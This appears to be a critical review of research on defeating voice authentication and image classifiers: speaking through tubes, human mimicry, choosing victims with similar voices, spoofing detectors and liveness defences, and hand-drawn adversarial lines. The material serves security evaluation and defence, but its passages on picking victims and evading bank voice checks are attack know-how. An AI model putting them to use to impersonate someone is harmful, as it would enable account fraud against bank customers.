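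Four of the five detectors distinguished tube speech from ordinary speech poorly, but with EERs of 30 to 35% they still did better than random guessing, which gives 50%. Ahmed and colleagues' statement that all five are "unable to distinguish" the two is therefore a little too strong. The fifth detector, the SVM version of Void, did worse than guessing and, on the whole, scored speech through a tube as more live than speech without one. This may be because the three tubes, whose lowest resonances are below 200 Hz, strengthen the low frequencies that Void treats as a sign of live speech.

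These detectors do much better on the attacks they were designed to catch. LA-LCNN has an EER of 9.26% on the ASVspoof test set, and Void's is below 12% on collections of synthetic speech. Speech through a tube is neither synthetic nor replayed, so it is debatable whether a detector that accepts it as genuine has made a mistake.

### Retraining on tubes

The researchers then retrained the detectors on speech from VoxCeleb, labeling clean recordings as genuine and tube recordings as attacks. The retrained detectors look for this particular trick rather than only for machine-made speech. Other researchers have similarly trained detectors on human imitators.

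Both ASVspoof detectors improved greatly after training on examples of speech through tubes. When set to accept all ordinary speech, LA-LCNN still accepted 19.2% of the tube recordings and PA-LCNN accepted 33.9%. A phone had played the speech into the tubes for the training examples, but the test recordings came from live speakers with different voices. What the detectors learned about tubes therefore carried over to new speakers and to live speech.

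In the second round, the researchers left out recordings from the three tubes used in the live study. LA-LCNN barely suffered, with its pass rate rising from 19.2% to 22.3%. PA-LCNN's pass rate doubled, from 33.9% to 67.8%. (The paper puts the increase in errors at 2 to 85%, but that range only fits the EERs.)

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the detectors overfit, meaning that they learn the peculiarities of their training examples and fail on anything new. That describes PA-LCNN well but LA-LCNN poorly, since LA-LCNN still caught more than three quarters of the recordings from tubes that were not in its training data. Overfitting also does not explain Void, which let through 87 to 92% of the attacks even when its training data included the test tubes. Void's 97 measurements may not capture much of how a tube changes a voice.

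All six single tubes were straight PVC pipes, and each of the three test pipes had the same diameter as one of the others, so LA-LCNN might recognise a pipe of a new length but still miss a cone, a box or a coiled tube. Ahmed and colleagues argue that an attacker can always switch to an object that changes the sound in a way the defender cannot predict. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the LA-LCNN result suggests that switching to a similar pipe would not be enough.

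A bank would also need to know how often the retrained detectors reject honest customers who cup a hand around the phone or call from a stairwell, because cupped hands and stairwells have resonances too. A test with twelve people reading sentences in a padded box is not enough to establish that rate.

### Passing both tests at once

In the live study, 61.6% of the predicted impersonations fooled the speaker model, and LA-LCNN passed 76.7% of the tube recordings. If the two outcomes are independent, the share of predicted attacks that succeed against both is

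0.767 × 0.616 ≈ 0.47.

The study did not measure whether fooling the speaker model and passing the detector are independent. The tubes that change a voice most may be both the best at producing a match and the easiest to detect, in which case the true share of recordings that do both is lower, but it could also be higher. If the 76.7% holds for the recordings in which the program had predicted an impersonation, that share is between 38% (if the two systems' failures overlap as little as possible) and 62% (if every recording that fooled the speaker model also passed the detector).

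Even at the lowest of these figures, the detector contributed little. It reduced successful attacks by a factor of about 1.3 assuming independence, and 1.6 at best. With unfamiliar tubes, the same multiplication gives 14% for the retrained LA-LCNN and 42% for the retrained PA-LCNN.

All of these figures are shares of predicted attacks. For a randomly chosen victim on the SpeechBrain model, the original LA-LCNN would lower the chance of success with a single tube from about 1.4% to about 1.1%. A given customer's protection comes far more from the small number of victims the attack can reach than from the detector.

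### What listeners noticed

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether people can hear the attack. They recruited 151 participants online and had each listen to ten pairs of recordings. Three pairs contained the same speaker twice, and three contained two speakers of the same sex. Another three paired a recording of someone speaking through a tube with the real voice of the person it had been mistaken for. The tenth pair checked whether participants were paying attention. For each pair, participants said whether they heard one speaker or two, and how natural the recordings sounded.

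| Pair | "Same speaker" | "Different speakers" | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube and victim | 16% | 72% | 12% |
| Two different speakers | 7% | 89% | 5% |
| The same speaker twice | 44% | 44% | 12% |

The 72% is less reassuring than it looks because, as the last row shows, listeners also judged 44% of the genuine pairs to be different people. A bank employee who blocked every caller whose voice seemed not to match would therefore turn away nearly half of the honest ones. Recognising unfamiliar voices is hard, and an employee who has never spoken to the customer is in the same position as these listeners.

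A human listener is more likely to notice that something is wrong with the sound than that the caller is the wrong person. Participants rated 63% of the tube recordings as unnatural, compared with 6% of the clean ones. Some of that unnaturalness may come from the phone that played VoxCeleb speech into the tubes in place of live participants. Many automated calls have no human listener, though, and Ahmed and colleagues did not try to make the attack sound natural.

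### Rejecting uncertain or unstable matches

Ahmed and colleagues suggest rejecting inputs about which the speaker model is unsure. They base this suggestion on VoxCeleb speech and did not test the rule on live speakers or anyone else. An attacker who can read the scores could search for a tube that gives a wider margin, but may not find one because only the length and diameter can be adjusted.

A related defence, *FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), tests how stable the speaker model's output is. It relies on the observation that a computed perturbation is so finely tuned that a small further distortion tends to spoil it, while genuine speech survives the same distortion. The system makes several distorted copies of each recording, runs them all through the speaker model, and measures how much the outputs vary. A classifier then flags recordings whose outputs vary more than those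 of genuine speech.

To choose the distortions, Wang and colleagues compared 15 of them on ECAPA-TDNN, one of the two designs in the tube study. For each recording they calculated

drop = similarity(original, enrolled voice) − similarity(distorted copy, enrolled voice).

With added white noise, the drop was 0.68 larger for adversarial recordings than for genuine ones, and still 0.59 larger when the attacker had tuned the perturbation to survive the noise. Smoothing the sound wave was far less reliable. The difference fell from 0.43 to −0.20 once the attacker prepared for it, so the attack had become more stable than genuine speech. Wang and colleagues kept six distortions, including noise, reverberation, compression and removing short stretches of sound. The full system reached 98.7% accuracy on adversarial recordings, with a 6.1% degradation on genuine ones. Against an attacker who knew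 how it worked, its accuracy was 84% in the worst case.

These accuracy figures cover five algorithms that compute perturbations, not attacks that people make. It is hard to predict how the method would work against a tube. The effect of a tube is probably less fragile than a computed perturbation, since most of the speaker model's outputs stayed the same when Ahmed and colleagues repeated their recordings. The similarity between attack and victim also averaged only 0.34 to 0.43, which leaves little room for a drop of 0.68. But only about half of the simulated impersonations worked with a real tube, so fairly small changes in the sound can undo a match.

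### Microphone arrays, other sensors and spoken challenges

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a better defence would draw on more than the features of the voice. Smart speakers already have some of the hardware, since many contain a ring of microphones. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, work first published in 2022, use the differences between these microphones to separate live speech from loudspeakers. At each frequency f, their "array fingerprint" is

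A(f) = standard deviation of log y₁(f), log y₂(f), …, log yₙ(f),

where yₖ is the sound at microphone k. Taking the spread removes whatever all the microphones have in common. Because they sit in a circle, the spread of their distances from the source changes little as the user moves around the room. What remains depends largely on the source, and a human head and a loudspeaker send out sound differently.

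In tests with 20 users and 14 playback devices, the system was right 99.84% of the time. Accuracy fell to an average of 93% for users whose voices were missing from the training data, with a low of 75%. Background noise of 65 decibels reduced accuracy to 86%. Meng and colleagues define a spoofed command mainly as one that a loudspeaker produces, and they used devices to play replayed speech, replayed speech with a corrected spectrum, and two kinds of computed attack. None of the tests involved a person imitating someone else or speaking through an object.

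The array might still detect a tube, because sound spreads differently from a narrow pipe than from a mouth. The measurements also distinguished the 20 users with 99.88% accuracy, which suggests that an array could check identity as well as liveness. But the defender has to own the microphones. A caller to a bank uses his own phone, and an ordinary call carries only one channel of sound.

*Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences for voice-controlled systems, describes other sensors that look for signs of life, such as breath, mouth movements or vibrations in the bones. A person speaking through a tube produces all of these too. A long pipe might weaken the puffs of breath that reach the microphone, and a camera would show the pipe, but the survey reports no test of either.

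Xu and colleagues warn that the tube attack can "effectively circumvent traditional liveness detection methods", because a real person speaks the words, and they ask future researchers to account for it. The tube changes the identity that the model assigns to the voice and leaves the words alone, so they are slightly inaccurate when they write that it turns a speaker's commands into harmful instructions.

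The warning also fits poorly with the survey's table of defences, which rates every form of liveness detection as effective against "spoofing attacks", a category that includes human impersonation and identical twins. A liveness test can stop a replayed or synthesised voice, but it has no basis for rejecting a living twin.

The same table gives a good rating to spoken challenges, in which the system asks for a response and allows a limited time to give it. This works against an attacker who has only a recording, but a live impostor can answer. A challenge may still help against a tube, because the right tube depends on the sentence, and a caller with a few seconds to answer would have to use a tube he already had, which might not work. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this, and Xu and colleagues note that challenges also take up honest users' time.

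### Live speech with a computed sound in the background

Even when a person is speaking, part of the input may be machine-made. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacks voice assistants by playing a short computed sound from a hidden loudspeaker as the user gives a command, so that the assistant recognizes a different command. Finding a suitable sound for a targeted attack took about 1,500 queries, or 25 minutes.

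Guo and colleagues report that the attack got past three liveness detection mechanisms more than 95% of the time, which they attribute to the live voice and the computed sound arriving together. The attack changes what the assistant hears but not whom it recognises, so it can't replace the tube. It does reveal a gap in testing for machine origin. Because the user's live voice arrives with the attack from the loudspeaker, a detector that finds a living speaker has established the origin of only part of the sound.

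### Synthetic speech that a detector flags less often

An attacker has reason to use a tube mainly when a detector blocks synthetic speech, which is easier to use. Recent work casts some doubt on how well detectors block it. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a speaker model's numerical description of a voice back into speech. The attacker needs no recording of the victim. He submits 50 recordings, uses their similarity scores to estimate the model's description of the victim's voice, and generates speech from that estimate.

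This attack succeeded 62 to 92% of the time against five verification models at the equal-error threshold, and 17 to 60% of the time at a stricter one. A second version, which keeps adjusting the voice, succeeded every time, with an average of about 300 queries at the equal-error threshold and 800 at the stricter one. The tube attack succeeded far less often, at 1.4% for a random victim. The two studies used different tasks, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

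Hwang and colleagues also ran a small test with one detector of synthetic speech, which flagged their program's output less often than that of YourTTS, an ordinary speech synthesiser. They explain that this is likely because their program aims to satisfy a speaker model and so may leave different artefacts from the ones the detector had learned. This somewhat weakens the claim that machines leave traces a detector can measure, since the traces may be there but a detector trained on other synthesisers may miss them.

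The result is weak evidence against detection in general. Hwang and colleagues call the test a "lightweight, prototype-level probe" and warn against reading it as a limitation of detectors as a class. Such recordings could also be used to train better detectors. The researchers did not include liveness tests, so wherever their attack needs a loudspeaker, it still has to get past a magnetometer or a microphone array.

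### What is known about banks

Banks use voice as a credential. Wang and colleagues (2024) name HSBC's Voice ID and Barclays' voice security as established products. People have also beaten such systems without any equipment. Xu and colleagues describe twins who got into each other's accounts, citing a 2017 BBC report, "BBC reporter fools bank voice-ID security".

Hwang and colleagues report that by early 2025 the major providers of speaker verification had restricted or prohibited academic testing of their services. The team applied for permission but did not get it, so they tested published models from Alibaba and NVIDIA instead. They expect commercial systems to behave similarly because these probably use similar designs.

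That expectation may be reasonable for the speaker model, but we can infer little from it about the rest of a bank's defences. A bank may add a spoofing detector, limit attempts, check the caller's number or ask for a password. Ahmed and colleagues tested none of these combinations, and their detectors were public baselines trained on data from 2019. The estimate of 47% therefore applies to a laboratory system. None of these studies shows how a phone-banking service in 2025 or 2026 would respond to a caller with a pipe.

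## Imitating a voice without any tool

A live imitation is human speech, so it should pass a test for machine-made speech. Its success then depends on whether the speaker model accepts it as the target's voice. The untrained participants in the tube study succeeded in only 6.2% of their unaided attempts. Other researchers have tested professional imitators and used speaker models to choose the targets.

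### What an imitator can change

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on how much a voice varies. Speakers can deliberately raise or lower their pitch, switch to falsetto, whisper, speak through the nose or put on an accent. An imitator can also copy a target's rhythm and choice of words. Anatomy, long-standing habits of movement and language background limit what else a speaker can change.

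An imitator therefore controls the buzz of the vocal folds better than the resonances of the vocal tract. Phoneticians call these resonances formants, and speaker models mostly rely on them.

With long practice, people may be able to change their voices more. Yang and colleagues cite studies of gender-affirming voice training in which transgender women changed both their pitch and their formant patterns. Amateurs in mimicry experiments have had far less time to practice.

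### Early tests with amateurs and professionals

Lau, Wagner and Tran (2004), in *Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Voice Mimicking*, attacked a verification system with the help of one man and one woman who knew nothing about mimicry. The system had 138 enrolled speakers from YOHO, a collection of recordings of people reading numbers aloud. It scored each attempt as

score = log P(speech | claimed speaker) − log P(speech | similar speakers)

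and accepted the caller if the score was above a threshold.

The researchers first used the same system to find the enrolled speakers of each imitator's sex who sounded most like them, least like them and in between. In each of four sessions, the imitators listened to 40 recordings of each target and repeated them one by one. At roughly the equal-error threshold, the system accepted the woman as her closest target in 15% of attempts and the man as his in 35%. (The paper also gives the woman's rate as 30%, but 6 successes in 40 attempts is 15%.) At a stricter threshold, which rejected all the other YOHO speakers, the rates were still 5% and 20%. For the other targets, the imitators did worse than the average YOHO speaker did without trying to imitate anyone.

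These results come from only two pairs of voices and a system more than 20 years old. Lau and colleagues also do not report how often the system would have accepted the two imitators as their closest targets if they had spoken normally, so the successes could come from the imitation, the existing resemblance, or both.

Professionals have had mixed results. González Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2013), in *I-vectors meet imitators*, recorded one professional Finnish imitator as five public figures. His imitations made the better of two speaker recognition systems accept the wrong person slightly more often, but the increase was much smaller than voice conversion or replayed recordings usually cause. A news release on later work by González Hautamäki, *Voice impersonators can fool speaker recognition systems* (2017), reports that two professionals imitated eight Finnish public figures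 and, for some of them, fooled both the automatic systems and human listeners.

The same release describes an untargeted attack, in which 60 Finnish speakers disguised their age. Sounding like a child made them harder for both systems and listeners to recognise. This would help someone avoid recognition, but not get into another person's account.

Feedback from the system also helps. *Impersonation from a Security Systems Point of View* describes a 2001 experiment by D. Elenius in which untrained speakers and one professional practised imitating a randomly chosen person. They could listen to the target and to themselves, and see the score a verification system gave them. The system accepted them significantly more often after training. People designed and carried out the attack themselves, and the program only provided the score.

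### Letting a program choose the victim

Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, returned to Lau's idea with newer speaker models and many more targets to choose from. They also separated the effect of choosing a similar target from the effect of imitating.

The participants were four men and two women, all native Finnish speakers with no training in mimicry. A speaker model compared about six minutes of each person's natural speech with the voices of 7,365 celebrities from VoxCeleb. For each person, the model picked the closest, median and furthest voices among the 44 Finnish celebrities, and another three among the rest, as targets to imitate. Each person also imitated two very famous people of their own sex, such as Leonardo DiCaprio.

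About five weeks later, the attackers read aloud sentences that the targets had spoken, using the attackers' own voices and not knowing whose words they were. A few days after that, they listened to the targets as often as they liked and read the same sentences again, this time imitating them. The researchers scored both versions with a second speaker model, which differed from the first in design and training data and gave the attackers no feedback.

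The targets kept their order on both models, with the attackers scoring highest against their closest targets and lowest against their furthest. The model that chose the targets was not especially accurate, with an equal error rate (EER) of about 13% on a VoxCeleb test, so an attacker could choose targets this way with a free and rather dated program.

Imitation itself had a much smaller effect. The table gives the average change in score, with 95% confidence intervals, when the attackers switched from their own voices to an imitation.

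| Target | Model that chose the targets | Model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | −9.7 ± 5.2 | −5.2 ± 3.9 |
| Median | +2.2 ± 4.3 | +9.2 ± 3.3 |
| Furthest | +5.9 ± 7.1 | +6.1 ± 4.3 |
| Very famous | −7.2 ± 4.3 | −0.5 ± 3.8 |

Imitation made the attack worse against the closest targets. Changing a voice that is already similar to the target's can help only a little and can easily make it less similar. Vestman and colleagues also suspect that people overact when they imitate someone they know well. They describe the gains against the median and furthest targets as not statistically significant, although on the model under attack both intervals exclude zero. Those gains started from low scores, and even the best averages stayed well below the real celebrities' averages. Vestman and colleagues report scores rather than the share of attempts that a system would accept, so their results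 cannot be compared with the 15% and 35% reported by Lau and colleagues.

Measurements of the recordings fit the account of what imitators can control. Most attackers moved their speaking rate towards the target's, but three of the men hardly changed their pitch. The researchers also aligned the two recordings and averaged the differences between their first three formants. Imitation reduced this average difference in 14 of 24 pairings, which is little better than chance.

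These attackers did not do well with human listeners either, even though a common explanation for weak results is that imitators try to sound right to people rather than match spectral measurements. When 225 people recruited online rated the similarity of pairs of recordings, imitation did not make the attackers sound more like their targets on average, although two of the men improved.

The study tested only six amateurs in a single session of imitation, so practice or talent might help. Kinnunen, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2018) report in *Can We Use Speaker Recognition Technology to Attack Itself?* that the imitators did not fool the model under attack, but this is an earlier account of the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the result.

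### Why the choice can matter more than skill

A speaker model that accepts a random stranger with probability p will, on average, accept an attacker's natural voice as p × N of the N people enrolled. Yang and colleagues cite a recent model with an EER of 0.39% on a standard VoxCeleb test. If that rate held for 7,365 customers, the model would accept an attacker as

0.0039 × 7,365 ≈ 29 of them,

without any imitation. A bank would probably use a stricter threshold, and its callers differ from celebrities in interviews. At a rate of 0.01%, the average attacker would have 0.7 matches, so many attackers would have none. But the number grows with the number of customers, and an attacker with recordings of them can use his own speaker model to look for likely matches.

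Skill matters more when the attacker can't choose a target with a similar voice. In *Testing voice mimicry with the YOHO speaker verification corpus*, Lau, Tran and Wagner (2005) tested six imitators, some of them professional linguists. The professionals could attack the system successfully, and the others had a good chance if they knew which enrolled speaker's voice was closest to their own. According to Vestman and colleagues, the professionals did better than the amateurs only against targets whose voices were less similar to their own.

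An attacker targeting a particular customer could instead look for a suitable imitator. Vestman and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers recruited 176 people online and used a speaker model to help find the best imitators for 53 targets. This approach requires an accomplice and more organisation than picking a convenient victim.

A twin's natural resemblance might be enough to pass a voice check. In 2017, a BBC reporter's twin passed a bank's check by posing as the reporter. The false claim of identity was deliberate, but the resemblance between twins comes from shared anatomy and usually a shared upbringing, so the twin's natural voice is not an adversarial input. If he also adjusts his voice to sound more like his brother, that adjustment is crafted, but a single success cannot show whether he passed because of it. The case shows that a voice check cannot safely accept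 speech just because it comes from a live human, but it provides little evidence about whether an unrelated person could do the same.

### How seriously to take imitation

MagLive's designers don't consider human imitation a real threat. The experiments mostly support this view when an untrained person imitates an arbitrary target without feedback. Vestman and colleagues themselves call mimicry "one of the weakest known attacks". An attacker who can use voice cloning also has little reason to practise an imitation.

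The evidence that imitation fails is weaker for skilled or well-prepared attackers. Professionals have fooled systems when imitating some targets, and feedback has improved people's success. The 2004 system sometimes accepted amateurs who imitated a victim with a voice similar to their own. On the newer model, choosing such a victim raised the scores, but the attack still failed. None of these experiments combined a professional, a well-chosen target and feedback on a current model. Most studies also had only one to six imitators, so they could easily have missed an unusually talented one.

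As detectors get better at blocking cloned voices, live imitation becomes more attractive to attackers. Vestman and colleagues expect that countermeasures would be hard to devise if imitation proved to be a threat.

### Detectors trained on imitators

A few researchers have tried to detect imitation directly. *Utilizing Speaker Profiles for Impersonation Audio Detection* (Gu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents IPAD, a Chinese dataset built from television and web entertainment shows. It contains 24,074 clips, or 23.5 hours of audio, with 408 imitators and 799 targets. The imitated clips come from performances, and the genuine clips are of the performers speaking as themselves. No speaker appears in both the training set and the main test set. A second test set contains singing and other material that did not appear in training.

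They first tested 28 detectors trained on the synthetic and converted speech of ASVspoof 2019. AASIST, a neural network that works directly on the sound wave, had an EER of 0.83% on the ASVspoof test and 47% on IPAD. The 28 detectors had EERs between 42% and 65% on the main IPAD test, roughly the level of guessing.

A test for machine origin should score both kinds of clip alike, because people produced both, though Gu and colleagues treat this result as a failure. The result confirms that such detectors offer no particular protection against imitators. It does not show that they would let the clips through, since an EER near 50% could also mean that a detector rejects both kinds. The researchers also did not run the imitations through a speaker model, so their suggestion that imitation can greatly increase the success of spoofing attacks goes beyond what they tested.

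After training on IPAD, the detectors had EERs of 23% to 33% on the main test and 27% to 37% on the unfamiliar material. Gu and colleagues then added speaker profiles, which record a person's age, home province, job and similar attributes. They reasoned that an imitator may copy a manner of speaking but retain traces of his own background. For each attribute, the program links training clips whose speakers share it, such as people with the same job, and learns a numerical description that reflects these links. It combines this description with ordinary audio features. At test time it uses only the audio, without the speaker's profile.

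Profiles lowered the EER of all six models tested, by an average of about 1.2 percentage points on the main test and 3.2 on the unfamiliar material. The best model had an EER of 22% on the main test and 24% on the unfamiliar material. At its equal-error threshold, it would flag more than one in five genuine clips, which makes it unusable for a bank. The gain on the main test is small enough that confirming it would take repeated training runs.

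Taking both kinds of clip from the same performers and shows removes some differences in recording conditions, but a detector could still use other differences to separate the clips without learning anything about imitation. By the paper's counts, genuine clips average 4.9 seconds and imitated ones 3.6 seconds in the main test, compared with 5.2 and 2.7 seconds in the unfamiliar material. About 20% of the genuine clips in the unfamiliar set are of something other than singing, compared with 1% of the imitations. Performances may also include music or sound effects that ordinary talk lacks.

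### A test with 100 clips

Zaman and Unoki (2026), in *Spectro-Temporal Modulation Representation Framework for Human-Imitated Speech Detection*, look for signs of imitation in how the energy of speech rises and falls. Their program splits the sound into 64 frequency bands, roughly as the inner ear does, and tracks the energy in each band. A two-dimensional Fourier transform then measures how quickly the energy changes over time and across bands. The researchers expect imitators to reproduce the overall spectrum better than these finer patterns.

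Zaman and Unoki's dataset has 50 genuine and 50 imitated clips, in several languages, for ten target speakers. The best version of their method analysed the sound in overlapping one-second windows and classified 71% of the clips correctly. Human listeners had classified 70% correctly in an earlier experiment, and Zaman and Unoki conclude that their method surpasses human performance.

A difference of one clip in 100 cannot support that conclusion. The 95% margin of error on 71 correct answers out of 100 is about nine percentage points. The 71% is also the best result from 12 combinations of features and classifiers, the lowest of which scored 60%. Picking the highest score on the test data makes a method look better than it is.

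The way the data was split raises a more serious doubt. The paper describes 100 clips in total but reports using 40 for training and 100 for testing. Unless the training clips came from elsewhere, they were also in the test set. The classifier behind the 71% result combines many randomised decision trees, a method that often labels its own training examples perfectly. If it got those 40 right, it classified only 31 of the 60 new clips correctly, or 52%, about what guessing would give.

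Recording conditions could also explain the result. The clips come from public online videos of the targets speaking and professional artists imitating them. Zaman and Unoki kept the less noisy portions but don't describe any attempt to match microphones, rooms or audio processing. Echo and background noise change how energy rises and falls, so the features could reflect where a clip was recorded as well as whether it was an imitation. Running the detector on only the pauses between words would help test this. If it still separated the two classes, it would be responding to the recording rather than the voice.

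### Whether the claimed person is speaking naturally

Detectors of imitation test for something that neither a machine-origin test nor a speaker model covers, namely whether a person is putting on a voice. A bank wants to know whether the claimed customer is speaking, and the answers do not always coincide:

| Caller | Machine-made speech? | Put-on voice? | Claimed customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker using a cloned voice | Yes | No | No |
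| Live imitator | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker whose natural voice resembles the customer's | No | No | No |
| Customer speaking in an unusual manner | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Customer speaking normally | No | No | Yes |

IPAD's genuine clips are of the imitators, so its detectors never compare an imitation with the target's own voice. Zaman and Unoki use the targets' speech, but their classifier receives only the clip, not the claimed identity. Neither study's detectors can therefore check whether a caller sounds like the bank customer he claims to be. A combined system could compare the caller with the customer's earlier calls and also look for signs of an assumed voice. It would still have little to detect if the attacker chose a victim who sounds like him and used his own normal voice.

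Yang and colleagues explain why better measurement may not remove this difficulty. They reject the idea that each person has a "voiceprint" as fixed and unique as a fingerprint. A voice changes with emotion, illness, age, listener and subject, and different people's voices overlap. The numbers that speaker models compute also reflect the words spoken, the microphone and the length of the recording. The models can tell speakers apart very well in tests without having found anything unique to each person.

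Earlier research on voice identification gives reason for caution. In 1962, Lawrence Kersta reported that comparing printed spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in speech, identified speakers correctly 99.65% of the time. In a later Michigan State University study of 34,996 comparisons, examiners who had to give an answer in conditions closer to police work wrongly identified a speaker in about 6% of cases and wrongly ruled one out in about 13%.

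Yang and colleagues recommend that forensic experts express the strength of voice evidence as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speaker).

"Different speaker" means someone from a relevant population. Suppose the only evidence is that a model with an EER of 0.39% accepted the caller. The model accepts 99.61% of genuine callers and 0.39% of strangers, so the ratio is about 255, which strongly supports the claimed identity. This assumes that an impostor would be a random stranger. If an attacker has picked a customer for whom the model accepts the attacker's natural voice 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 99.61/60, or about 1.7, and the acceptance provides almost no support for the claimed identity.

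## Lines and words drawn by hand on images and objects

A few thick lines are much easier to copy by hand than tiny changes to thousands of pixels. In two 2023 studies, a program worked out which lines would change an image classifier's answer, and people then drew them, much as the speakers in the tube study followed a computed plan. Handwritten labels don't need a program, because people can choose the words themselves.

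### A program that places straight lines

Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial images that people can make by drawing lines with an ordinary marker pen. They call each set of lines an adversarial tag, after graffiti. They targeted a small version of YOLOv8, a widely used image model. This version sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. The program that designs the tags has white-box access to the model.

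Every line is black, straight and about as thick as a whiteboard marker's, so four numbers define it: the coordinates of its two ends. The program builds up a tag in rounds of 100 steps:

1. Add ten random lines to the ones already in the tag.
2. Calculate how strongly the model's output would respond if each line's ends moved slightly.
3. Keep the lines with the strongest response, one more than the tag had before, and discard the others.
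4. Move the ends of the remaining lines, step by step, in the direction that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label.

The tag grows by one line per round, up to a limit the researchers set. They call the method "generate-and-prune". The random additions matter because step 4 can only improve a line gradually, so a line that starts in a useless place tends to stay useless.

People do not copy lines exactly. They get the angle, proportions, size or position slightly wrong. A second version of the program therefore makes four imperfect copies of the tag at each step. It moves the ends of the lines at random by up to 2.5% of the picture's width or height (2.5 mm on a picture 10 cm wide) and erases a quarter of the ink. It then adjusts the lines to raise the sum

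−log P(original label | picture with copy 1) − … − log P(original label | picture with copy 4),

which grows as the model becomes less confident in the original label across the copies. A tag that works only in one exact position scores poorly.

Khachaturov and colleagues first tested the tags digitally, on 500 ImageNet photographs. One line changed the model's top label in 15.2% of them, four lines in 54.8%, nine in 81.8% and twelve in 87.8%.

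Any change of label counted as a success. Two lines changed one image's label from volcano to sundial, but other changes were less striking, such as cockatoo to albatross and tree frog to chameleon. ImageNet has many similar classes like these, which makes an untargeted attack easier.

Targeted attacks worked poorly even on the computer. Khachaturov and colleagues think that straight black lines offer too little freedom to reach a chosen label and would have to be placed very precisely. The model often gave a label close to the intended one, such as "barn spider" when the target was "tarantula". The paper's introduction claims that nine lines are enough to "reliably control" the model in over 80% of cases, but the exact figure, 81.8%, is how often the label changed, not how often the attacker chose the new one.

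### Four people with a marker

Four people then tried to copy the tags. For each picture, they had a printed sheet with the original, the tag's lines on a white background, the original with the lines added, and another copy of the original to draw on. The study used 20 pictures and four kinds of tag (targeted and untargeted, each with and without the allowance for drawing errors), so the four people made 320 drawings in total. The researchers scanned the sheets and gave the pictures to the model.

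The model gave only 65.9% of the unmarked originals the same label after they were printed and scanned. The researchers discarded every drawing whose unmarked companion had changed its label, because the scan rather than the ink could have changed the drawing's label. They also excluded pictures on which the computed lines had not worked before being copied by hand, so that the result would measure only the copying.

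Among the remaining untargeted drawings, the label changed in 77.8% of cases with the error-tolerant method and 46.2% without it. The hand-drawn copy led to the same wrong label as the computed version in 25.9% of cases with the method and 7.7% without it, so an attacker could rarely predict the wrong label even with the better method.

The paper does not give the counts behind these figures, but all its percentages fit 21 successes in 27 drawings for the error-tolerant method and 18 in 39 for the other. If these counts are right, the two methods, which each began with 80 drawings, produced almost the same number of successes. The error-tolerant tags worked more often after people copied them, but fewer of them worked on the computer, presumably because it is harder to find lines that work in many slightly different positions. The 66 drawings include copies of the same picture by different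 people, so they are weaker evidence than 66 separate pictures would be.

Nobody drew random lines for comparison. A model that changes its label after a scan might also change it after a few random strokes, so it is unclear how much of the 77.8% depends on where the program put the lines.

Adding more lines changed the label more often on the computer, but seemed to change it less often when people drew the lines. The table shows how often the label changed, with the counts that fit the published percentages.

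| Method | 3 to 7 lines | 8 to 12 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Error-tolerant | 100% (8 of 8) | 68.4% (13 of 19) |
| No allowance for errors | 62.5% (10 of 16) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Khachaturov and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to copy many lines accurately. That is plausible, but the pictures may also have differed, because the program could use fewer lines than the maximum. Pictures that needed only a few lines may have had labels that were easy to change, which would also make a sloppy copy more likely to work. Having people copy tags of different sizes onto the same pictures would separate the two explanations.

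### Black tape beside a paper cup

The researchers also tried the method on a real scene containing a paper cup. They restricted the lines to a rectangle that did not overlap the cup. Four students with no art training copied a printed plan with black tape, which the researchers could remove after each attempt.

Before the attack, the model labelled the cup "beer glass" with 87% confidence. Every copy changed this label, even when the tape was noticeably out of place, so the attack worked as an untargeted one. Copying again changed which wrong label appeared. The plan that made no allowance for errors produced "nail" on the computer, but the students' copies of it produced "bucket" twice and "paintbrush" twice.

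This is evidence that the marks can work through a camera and without touching the object. But it comes from a single scene, and the model's original answer was already wrong, since it called a paper cup a beer glass.

### Twenty people copying curves

Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, use curves instead of straight lines. Each is a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that four control points define:

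B(x) = (1 − x)³P₁ + 3x(1 − x)²P₂ + 3x²(1 − x)P₃ + x³P₄.

As x goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₁ to P₄, while P₂ and P₃ bend it. The program moves the control points to lower the model's confidence in the correct label. Like the error-tolerant tags, the doodles have to work when slightly misplaced, so the program tests them under ten random distortions at each step. Once a doodle works, the program also starts to shrink it, saving a smaller version only if it succeeds under ten new random distortions.

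Nara and Matsui trained two classifiers with different internal designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, to recognise the 101 classes of Caltech-101, another collection of photographs. They avoided ImageNet because it has so many classes, some of them very similar, that an untargeted attack could easily succeed. That objection applies to the adversarial tags. For each classifier, they took 400 pictures that it had labelled correctly.

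Twenty people aged 32 to 68 then copied the doodles that had worked on the computer. They drew freehand in image editors on their own computers or tablets, and most used Microsoft Paint.

| Classifier | Curves | Worked by computer, of 400 | Copies that worked | Share of copies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
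| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

(The paper's text gives 53 and 171 for the human copies on ResNet-50, but in the paper's own table those are the computed successes on ViT-B/32.)

These results are firmer than the ones for adversarial tags because the study had more people and many more pictures, and everything stayed digital, so printing and scanning couldn't affect the results. But nobody drew on paper or on an object. The 84% also leaves out the pictures for which the program found no working doodle. People succeeded on 208 of all 400 pictures, or 52%.

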